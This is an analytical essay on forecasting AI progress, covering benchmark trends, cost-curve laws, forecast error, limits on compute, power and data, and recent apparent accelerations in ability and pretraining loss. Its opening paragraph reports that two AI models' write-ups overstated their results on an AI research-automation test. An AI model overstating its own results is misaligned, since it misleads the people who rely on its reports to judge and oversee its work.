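In October 2026 Epoch AI reported on a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

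A month earlier, the best FrontierMath score had been 94 per cent. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, although Todd had expected a gap between solving problems with known answers and discovering anything new. Feedback may matter more than whether a problem is new. A model can check a proof line by line with little computation, but it can learn whether a training method works only through an expensive experiment, and a small experiment may not predict the result of a large one.

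Epoch AI's test cannot show whether this failure is shrinking. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Repeating the test with a method published after those models finished training would answer the question.

### Which failures shrink

Some failures become less common as models become more capable. Forecasters who expect these to persist will underestimate AI, as the tournament's forecasters did with the Olympiad. The benchmark doesn't measure other failures, so they can remain even if a model scores 100 per cent. Ignoring them leads forecasters to overestimate how much AI does in practice, as Hinton did.

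Scores for several generations of models on the same task are the most direct evidence that a failure is shrinking. Forecasting itself is a good example. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares AI forecasters with a team of professionals on Metaculus, where zero means equal skill and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
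| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

By mid-2025 the gap had been growing for half a year, but a forecast that extended this trend would have been less accurate than one that assumed no change. Around then, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a claim he withdrew a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Each season uses new questions and scores vary a great deal between them, so results from a few seasons can easily mislead in either direction.

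A weakness that has been shrinking can also disappear suddenly. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, a Claude model first finished the video game Pokémon Red in May 2026, after months of play. In June, a newer Claude model finished the game's remake in about 50 hours.

Researchers can find out what a benchmark leaves out by having the eventual users judge the same work, as METR did with maintainers. If the gap between benchmark scores and users' judgments narrows from one model to the next, general progress is closing it. If scores rise but users don't judge the work to be any better, the benchmark no longer tracks what they need. Researchers can also change the test conditions. If METR's agents had been able to respond to the maintainers' objections and had then won approval, the one-attempt rule would largely explain the original rejections.

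New kinds of task serve the same purpose. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now matches the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but asks how far this extends to conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Standard contests leave such questions out, so success in them doesn't show whether AI can answer conditional questions equally well.

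For obstacles outside the model, a forecaster can ask whether a perfect model would still face them. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. They grow faster than they are put to use, as regulation slows their rollout from one city to the next. A better model does not shorten a city's approval process, except perhaps by strengthening the case for approval.

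Experts have already guessed which of some of AI's failures will last. In the 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of its expert members would call each of several weaknesses serious at the end of 2030. The median answers were 20 per cent for memory, 30 per cent for shallow reasoning and 35 per cent for made-up facts. They were higher for acting in the physical world and for generalising to unfamiliar problems, both at 50 per cent, and for metacognition, a model's awareness of what it does not know, at 55 per cent. The experts disagreed widely. For acting in the physical world, the middle half of their answers ran from 30 to 75 per cent.

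## How far ahead a trend can be projected

The third premise of the case against snapshot forecasts is that efficiency will keep improving throughout the forecast period. Price and efficiency data for generative AI go back only a few years, which is too short to test that premise. Records for solar panels, chemicals and computer chips span several decades, and researchers have used them to measure how quickly projections of a trend lose accuracy.

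### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now speak of Moore's law for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = *A* × e^(−*rt*)

Here *A* is the starting cost, *r* the rate of improvement and *t* the time in years. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles:

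cost = *B* × (cumulative output)^(−*w*)

Suppose cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, as in Wright's law, and factories double their output every year. Cumulative output then also doubles every year, so cost falls by a constant 20 per cent a year, as in Moore's law, and both laws fit perfectly. If yearly output then stops growing, the next three doublings of cumulative output take two, four and eight years. After those 14 years, Wright's law gives a cost of 51 per cent of its level when growth stopped, and Moore's law gives 4 per cent.

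Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past date, they fitted each formula to the earlier data only and checked its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Forecast accuracy depended far less on which of the remaining formulas they used than on which technology they were forecasting.

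The two laws performed alike because output usually grew exponentially. If cumulative output grows at a rate *g*, Wright's law with *w* = *r*/*g* gives the same forecasts as Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that the measured values closely matched this relation. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size.

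This record therefore provides little evidence about industries that stop growing, where the laws' predictions differ. AI prices have fallen while the industry grew very fast. A forecaster who projects them forward by date alone assumes either that the growth will continue or that the price declines don't depend on it. Some gains in training efficiency do seem to depend on growth, since they increase with the size of the training run.

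### A random walk with drift

How wrong should a forecaster expect to be? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. They modelled the natural logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + noise

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, and the noise is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In a random walk, a shock that raises the cost in one year also raises it in every later year, so a forecast should start from the latest cost rather than from a fixed trend line. If costs scattered around such a line, the shock would have no lasting effect.

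To forecast *τ* years ahead from *m* past yearly changes, the forecaster averages those changes and projects the average forward. Errors come from two places. New shocks add up, contributing a variance of *K*²*τ*. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats that mistake for every year of the forecast, which contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Altogether:

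error variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With four yearly changes in AI data, the variance in units of *K*² is 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a forecast two years ahead and 5 + 25/4 = 11.25 for one five years ahead.

| Past yearly changes (*m*) | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 35.0 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 16.3 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 13.0 |

Errors in the estimated rate and future shocks contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In a ten-year forecast based on four years of data, the error comes mostly from the estimated rate, while in one based on 33 years of data, it comes mostly from future shocks.

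The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). With four changes the multiplier is 3, which raises 3 to 9 and 11.25 to about 34. Monthly data would help in estimating *K* because they show more of the noise, but they would hardly improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last readings and the time between them. AI researchers can compare thousands of models, but they have only a few years of history.

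To turn these units into a range of costs, a forecaster needs a value for *K*. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, and the fitted relationship gives a *K* of about 0.55 for a cost that halves every year. The central forecast is then a 32-fold fall over five years. With four past changes and a known *K*, one standard deviation is √11.25 × 0.55 ≈ 1.8 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 6 in either direction. That gives a range from a 5-fold to a 200-fold fall, with about a one in three chance that the actual change will lie outside it.

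Even so, a snapshot forecast that assumes no fall in cost is likely to be too high. Under this formula, the chance that the cost will be no lower in five years is about 3 per cent. That estimate is somewhat too low, because good and bad years tend to come in runs and actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Doubling the variance raises the chance to about 9 per cent. A short record can therefore give good reason to expect improvement, but little basis for estimating its size.

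Farmer and Lafond allowed for the runs by adding a correlation between successive shocks. The predicted errors then matched the actual ones well at most horizons up to 20 years. The forecasts showed no clear bias for the first 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although few of the technologies had enough data to check. Experts have not always done better; for several decades, they underestimated US nuclear power costs by roughly a factor of three.

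### What a trend break does to the formula

The model assumes that each technology's drift and noise level stay constant over time. It also requires a stable unit of measurement, which is hard to find even for ordinary goods. Television sets from the end of the record are much better than those from the beginning, and AI models change far faster than televisions did.

The test also relies partly on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster early in the life of one of those technologies could not have known to exclude it.

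A trend break changes the drift itself. Suppose a cost halves every year for four years, almost without noise, and then starts to fall by only 20 per cent a year. The measured *K* is close to zero, so the formula forecasts a 32-fold fall over the next five years with little uncertainty. The actual fall is about 3-fold, and the earlier data contain no sign of the change.

Several of the technologies in the study had such breaks, and the measured errors include their effects. Those errors are a fair guide for AI only if its trends break about as often and as severely. After a break, a forecaster must also choose between keeping old data that give the wrong rate and estimating the new rate from a shorter record. With only two yearly changes since the break, the variance five years ahead is 17.5 units instead of 11.25. Anyone who projects AI ability from the arrival of reasoning models in September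 2024 has a record about that short.

### Do long trends last longer?

People who project trends often appeal to a simple rule: what has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. One version of it is exact. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in a trend's lifetime, the chance that a trend of age *m* lasts another *τ* years is:

chance = *m* / (*m* + *τ*)

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Under the rule, a trend of that age has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another 4 years and a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 16.

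The second figure is absurd. If chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year, spending has to rise about threefold a year to supply the rest of the growth. After 16 years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost more than $3,000 trillion, many times the world's annual economic output. The rule fails here because it uses only the trend's age, when we also know that there isn't enough money to continue the trend for that long.

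The rule works better where each source of improvement has a successor. *The real cost of sequencing* explains that decades of exponential progress in computing were a series of S-curves, in which one innovation after another took off and then levelled out. A long record of progress shows that replacements kept arriving in time, and it is evidence about the future as long as whatever produced those replacements still produces them.

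Moore's law held partly because the chip industry used it to plan its research. The industry also spent more and more to keep up. Under a companion rule called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which is a thousandfold rise over 40 years.

Farmer and Lafond's results give the rule some indirect support. Their forecasts became more accurate as they used longer records, up to 16 years, roughly as one would expect if rates of improvement were stable. This shows that a long record helps to measure a rate, but they did not test whether old trends break less often than young ones.

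### Chips, the driver that compounds

For AI, then, a trend's drivers are a better guide to how far it can be projected than its age. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth and better chips for the rest.

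The gain from chips seems most likely to last, because each generation builds on the previous one. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, a chip from 2016, but does roughly 200 times the work, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Over roughly nine years, that is again a gain of about 49 per cent a year.

Performance per watt has also risen steadily. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading chips has doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) gives a slower rate of 28 per cent a year for the chips developers used in training. Over six years, these rates compound to gains of 7.5-fold and 4.4-fold, which would make a large difference to a forecast of electricity use.

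Some of the gains in these figures cannot be repeated. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, so competition could make computing cheaper without any better engineering, but only until that margin is gone. The underlying trend would stop if nobody could find successors to today's chip designs at a price buyers will pay. Nobody can predict when that would happen the way they can predict when a budget will run out.

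### Spending and the share of the world's chips

Spending can grow much faster than the economy only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. If all AI investment grew at that rate and the world economy did not grow, AI investment would reach 10 per cent of output in a little over four years and 100 per cent in less than nine.

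The companies' own cash is a nearer limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by only 23 per cent a year, and that their capital spending was on course to exceed that cash flow around the third quarter. A company can spend more than its cash flow by borrowing or selling shares, but it then depends on lenders and investors who expect future revenue.

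Individual developers' compute has been growing faster than the industry's, which temporarily hides the limit. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Together they probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, their share starts at 20 per cent and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five.

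From then on, they could grow only as fast as factories produced chips. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Growth in chip production has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

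Progress would continue even if spending grew more slowly. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, their total compute would still grow for years, and each new batch of chips would be better than the last.

### Electrical power

Growth in power capacity has a similar limit. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. At that pace, it would match the combined average output of all US power stations (477 GW in 2023) in about five years. OpenAI forecast slower growth, to the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

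The 2024 study on scaling to 2030 shows how a projection can mix gains that compound with gains that cannot. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts in all. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger if the trend continued, but it would not need 5,000 times the power:

4 (more efficient chips) × 2 (8-bit arithmetic) × 3 (longer runs) = 24

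5,000 / 24 ≈ 200 times the power, or about 6 GW

More efficient chips can continue to reduce the power needed after 2030, but the change from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic happens only once. Training runs can become three times longer, from 72 days to about seven months, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely ever to exceed a year, because developers would rather start again with better methods. Lower precision and longer runs together account for a factor of six in the 24-fold saving, and both will be largely used up by 2030. A forecaster who extended the full 24-fold trend into the 2030s would therefore greatly underestimate demand for power.

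Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electrical power, using several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the run, since some steps must wait for others | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible, and that power would be the first constraint. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a follow-up that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated that the necessary chips and buildings would cost more than $100 billion and did not expect power to be a bottleneck before 2028.

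Construction has kept up so far. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta plans one of 3.7 million by January 2028. If the record kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about 6 million by then, so it will fall behind its trend unless another site is larger than Meta's.

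It is less certain that anyone will use all this for one training run. The study of limits estimates only what is feasible, and the leading developers may find better uses for the chips. A developer that now uses 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models, would have to increase its training compute nearly sevenfold every year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. Epoch AI also has little data on the closed models released since early 2025, so its fivefold trend may describe recent years less well than earlier ones.

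### Text and other training data

The supply of human writing grows very slowly by the standards of AI. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and expected it to grow by half by 2030, or around 7 per cent a year. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide it evenly between larger models and more data, they need about 2.2 times as much data each year as the year before.

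Images, video and audio might triple the supply of training data, but at that rate of growth the increase would last less than a year and a half. Developers can also train on the same text several times, with diminishing benefit. The 2025 follow-up projected that public text would last until at least 2027, and *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around 2029.

Synthetic data could remove the limit on training data in some fields. In mathematics and programming, computers can generate exercises and check a model's answers, so the supply of data grows with the supply of chips. Biology often needs laboratory work, which cannot be sped up in the same way. A trend in AI ability measured mainly on code may therefore last longer than one measured on medical research.

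### The pace that would remain

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If developers reach the limits on spending and power, and only chips keep improving, at 49 per cent a year, the next 10,000-fold increase would take 23 years. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly concludes that repeating this decade's scaling would take until about 2050 if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by around 2029.

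Better algorithms would add to that, though perhaps less than they do now if some of their gains depend on larger runs. The third premise looks fairly safe for forecasts of cost and energy up to about 2028. A forecast that assumes today's rates will continue until 2035 needs an argument that something will replace the growth in spending.

### Researchers and AI's part in research

More research could be that replacement, but researchers take a long time to train. A company can hire scientists away from other fields, but that again raises AI's share of a limited supply. Researchers also aren't interchangeable. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

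Each further improvement also takes researchers more effort than the last, so a fixed number of them would make slower and slower progress. They have already made some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, which they could do only once.

AI systems could supply the extra effort, and their use in research is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. That rate cannot last long, since twelve monthly doublings would turn $1 million a month into about $4 billion a month. The growth reflects researchers adopting a new tool, and is weak evidence of how much faster their research goes.

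Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research each unit of compute produces on those tasks. The share cannot exceed 100 per cent, but that doesn't make its effect small. The remaining tasks still need people, and they hold back everything else. In Tadepalli's model, with *α* as AI's share of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only to:

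maximum output = output of people alone × (1 − *α*)^(−2.56)

The maximum output is about 6 times what people produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and more than 360 times if it can do 90 per cent. Automating the last few tasks raises the maximum most, so a forecaster who thinks of automation as a steady climb from 0 to 100 per cent will underestimate its effect near the end.

A fixed number of chips limits this labour, however, because each newly automated task leaves less compute for the others. Progress can keep accelerating only if research per unit of compute also rises faster than ideas become harder to find. Tadepalli measures this as a return, where a value above 1 means that doubling the total research effort more than doubles the research that the same chips can do. Continued acceleration requires both this return and the corresponding return for AI's share of tasks to be above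 1. The first is estimated at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the second at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

In simulations that sampled these uncertain inputs, research kept accelerating without more chips or people in 49 per cent of cases. This never happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth where efficiency improved fastest. Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains range from less than 2-fold a year to 6-fold or more, so whether AI progress in the 2030s slows to the pace set by its chips or speeds up without more of them could depend on which estimate is right.

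The result probably overstates the case for acceleration in one respect, because the model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments need. An AI system that generated a hundred new training methods in an afternoon would still have to wait for chips to test them.

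## Telling a one-off gain from a lasting change of pace

AI progress has appeared to speed up three times since the start of 2024. Scores on tests of ability began to rise faster in 2024, Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026. Each could be a one-off gain or a lasting change of pace. The critics' third premise is that efficiency will keep improving, but that does not determine which rate to project. A forecast that treats a one-off gain as a lasting change will be too high, and the opposite mistake will make it too low. In both cases, the forecast will be off by a larger factor each year.

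### A step and a new slope

A logarithmic chart helps tell a one-off gain from a lasting change of pace. It gives every doubling the same height, so anything that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line, and the slope of the line is the pace. A one-off gain appears as a step, after which the line continues at its old slope, while a lasting change of pace changes the slope. On an ordinary chart, the same steady doubling curves upwards, so the latest year always looks like an acceleration.

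In an invented example, the best time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months. Suppose developers find a training method that makes horizons 2.4 times longer and build it into their models over a year. Alternatively, suppose the doubling time falls to four months and stays there.

| Time horizon (hours) | Old trend | One-off gain in year 1 | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
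| After 1 year | 3.3 | 8 | 8 |
| After 2 years | 11 | 26 | 64 |
| After 3 years | 35 | 86 | 512 |

After one year, a one-off gain and a lasting change of pace look identical. A company usually needs several releases to get the full benefit of a new method, so even a one-off gain arrives gradually and at first looks like a faster trend. After two years the two cases differ by a factor of only 2.4, which a few unusually good or bad models could hide.

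Anthropic's scores on the ECI give a real example of a one-off gain that looked like a lasting change of pace. The ECI needs no logarithmic axis, because a model's score already rises with the logarithm of its training compute. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's best model 134.3 points in October 2024 and 141.8 in February 2025, when the company released its first reasoning model, which is a pace of 22 points a year. The pace fell to 9 points a year over the next seven months, so the average for the whole eleven months was 13.5, close to the 12 points a year of the eight months before October 2024. Anyone who fitted a line in February 2025 would have reported that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, but the speed-up had disappeared by September.

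### Pretraining stalled and ability did not

In late 2024, many commentators said that pretraining had stalled and that this would slow AI progress. Two years later, OpenAI's Pachocki released the loss of 13 base models, which are models as they come out of pretraining. The figures partly support the first claim. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

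The commentators were wrong to expect the stall in pretraining to last. Loss has fallen quickly in OpenAI's newer models, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes as confirmation from inside a leading company that pretraining still works. The commentators were also wrong to expect ability to stall. The best ECI score was 130.0 in June 2024. Twelve weeks later, in September, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6. At the old pace of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about a year. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

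METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth per year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated it with more tasks and found that it doubled about every four months across the models of 2024 and 2025, which is about 8-fold growth per year.

Analyses differ on the size and date of the change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that ECI progress became 90 per cent faster in April 2024 and that growth in the time horizon became 40 per cent faster in October. A 40 per cent speed-up shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months, not four. The first reasoning models came out five months after April, so either the fitted date is imprecise or something else contributed to the speed-up.

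Part of the apparent acceleration in time horizons may come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this range between 2023 and late 2024, so a steady rise in ability would have looked like an acceleration during that period. This cannot explain why horizons kept growing quickly beyond 30 minutes, or why the ECI sped up too.

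Errors in the human times are a smaller worry. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The analysis did not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and mean that the true horizon is growing faster than METR estimates.

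### Eight curves and data they had not seen

Epoch AI tested the 2024 change more formally in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | What it assumes about the pace |
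|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One constant pace for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a jump allowed between them |
| Broken line | Constant, or with one change at whichever date fits best |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
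| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, as Nagy and colleagues had done with formulas for technology costs. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured the errors in the following months, then repeated this, adding one model at a time until the end of the record. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also tried four ways of choosing the data, such as counting only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases of three companies, and checked whether dropping observations changed which curve performed best.

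Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. This suggests that the change in 2024 was both a one-off gain and a change of pace.

But for any single measure, several of the accelerating curves fit about equally well. Their projections are close over six months but differ enormously over five years. Both a constant faster pace and a pace that is still rising fit the data, so the comparison is much stronger evidence against the old trend than for any particular replacement. Epoch AI also decided to separate reasoning models from the others after it was clear that they mattered, an advantage no forecaster had in early 2024.

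On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The speed-up may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change.

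### Was reinforcement learning only catching up?

Several commentators accepted the speed-up but argued in 2025 and early 2026 that it could not last. Developers had used very little compute for reinforcement learning before 2024, so they could increase that amount quickly without increasing their budgets much.

Suppose that pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Raising reinforcement learning compute tenfold takes the total from 101 units to 110. A second tenfold increase takes it to 200, which a company can manage in a year of normal growth. A third takes it to 1,100. If each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of ability, the first two gains arrive quickly, and after that reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the company's whole supply of compute.

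On this account, the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 was a one-off gain spread over two years. Its proponents expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, with the time horizon again doubling about every seven months. After two years of doubling every four months, the horizon would remain about six times longer than the old trend would have made it.

The slowdown had not appeared by the summer of 2026. The best ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI's scores show no new record from then to the start of August, but two-month gaps between records are normal. METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success roughly doubled in May 2026.

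A related forecast, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), has done worse. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February 2026 and found that the curve had already passed its inflection point, after which each year should add fewer hours than the last. They also proposed a model in which base ability and reasoning ability improve at separate rates, and it too implied an inflection point in the near future. The May result fits poorly with a curve already past its steepest part, though one result cannot rule out an S-curve that slows later.

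The catch-up argument could still prove correct by the end of 2027. Even if it is right about reinforcement learning, it may be wrong about the total gain, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again around the time the gains from reinforcement learning were supposed to shrink.

### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to the OpenAI figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new pace lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

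The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss, so that model does not cause the break. The ratio depends on the fit and ranges from roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's later work.

A steady increase in compute would not produce such a break, because each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. So OpenAI's pretraining must have become much more effective, or only appeared to.

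One candidate for a one-off gain is a backlog of delayed improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then scaled up several times with compute it had not been able to use. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a major training run of three to four months. gw is not certain of this account but considers it the leading explanation.

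Over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, the slow and fast periods together average between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. If the backlog account is right, and OpenAI's research produced improvements at a steady rate but released them unevenly, this average is the underlying pace. It is about twice the old slope and less than a third of the new one. In that case, the old slope gave too low a forecast because improvements were slow to be released, and the new one would give too high a forecast because OpenAI was catching up.

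The second possible explanation is a measurement error. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports concern that the figures may not correct for this.

Suppose the old tokenizer splits a code file into 250 tokens, and a model's loss averages 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model averages 1.00 per token and appears worse. This error would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the old slope too shallow, which would exaggerate the ratio of 7. It would not make the loss fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. It also explains a decline spread over several newer models less easily than it explains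 a single odd value.

A third possible explanation is that AI now does enough of the research to speed it up. This fits poorly with when the break began. The loss began to improve with GPT-5.3, a version of which came out on 5 February 2026. If its main training run took three to four months, OpenAI settled on the method by about October or November 2025, when coding agents were considerably weaker. AI help is more plausible for the models that followed. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects that a burst of advances in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027, which suggests that he does not regard the drop in 2026 as that burst.

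### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss in reply. METR thinks the decline in Anthropic's loss also sped up in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies measured loss on different text, so the sizes of the two declines cannot be compared.

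Anthropic's loss fell steadily before 2026, which shows that the 2024 stall was largely a problem at OpenAI and not a limit on pretraining. Because Anthropic never stalled, it should have had no large backlog to release, and a change in OpenAI's tokens cannot affect Anthropic's figures. If Anthropic's loss really did start falling faster in 2026, at least one cause was common to both companies, possibly AI-assisted research or larger training runs on newer chips. But the speed-up at Anthropic is faint, and the backlog remains the simplest explanation of why OpenAI's was so much larger.

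### Why the ability scores did not bend

Neither the ECI nor METR's own combined index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues describe, shows a break at the time corresponding to the apparent improvement in pretraining in 2026. If pretraining became so much better, ability scores might be expected to rise faster as well.

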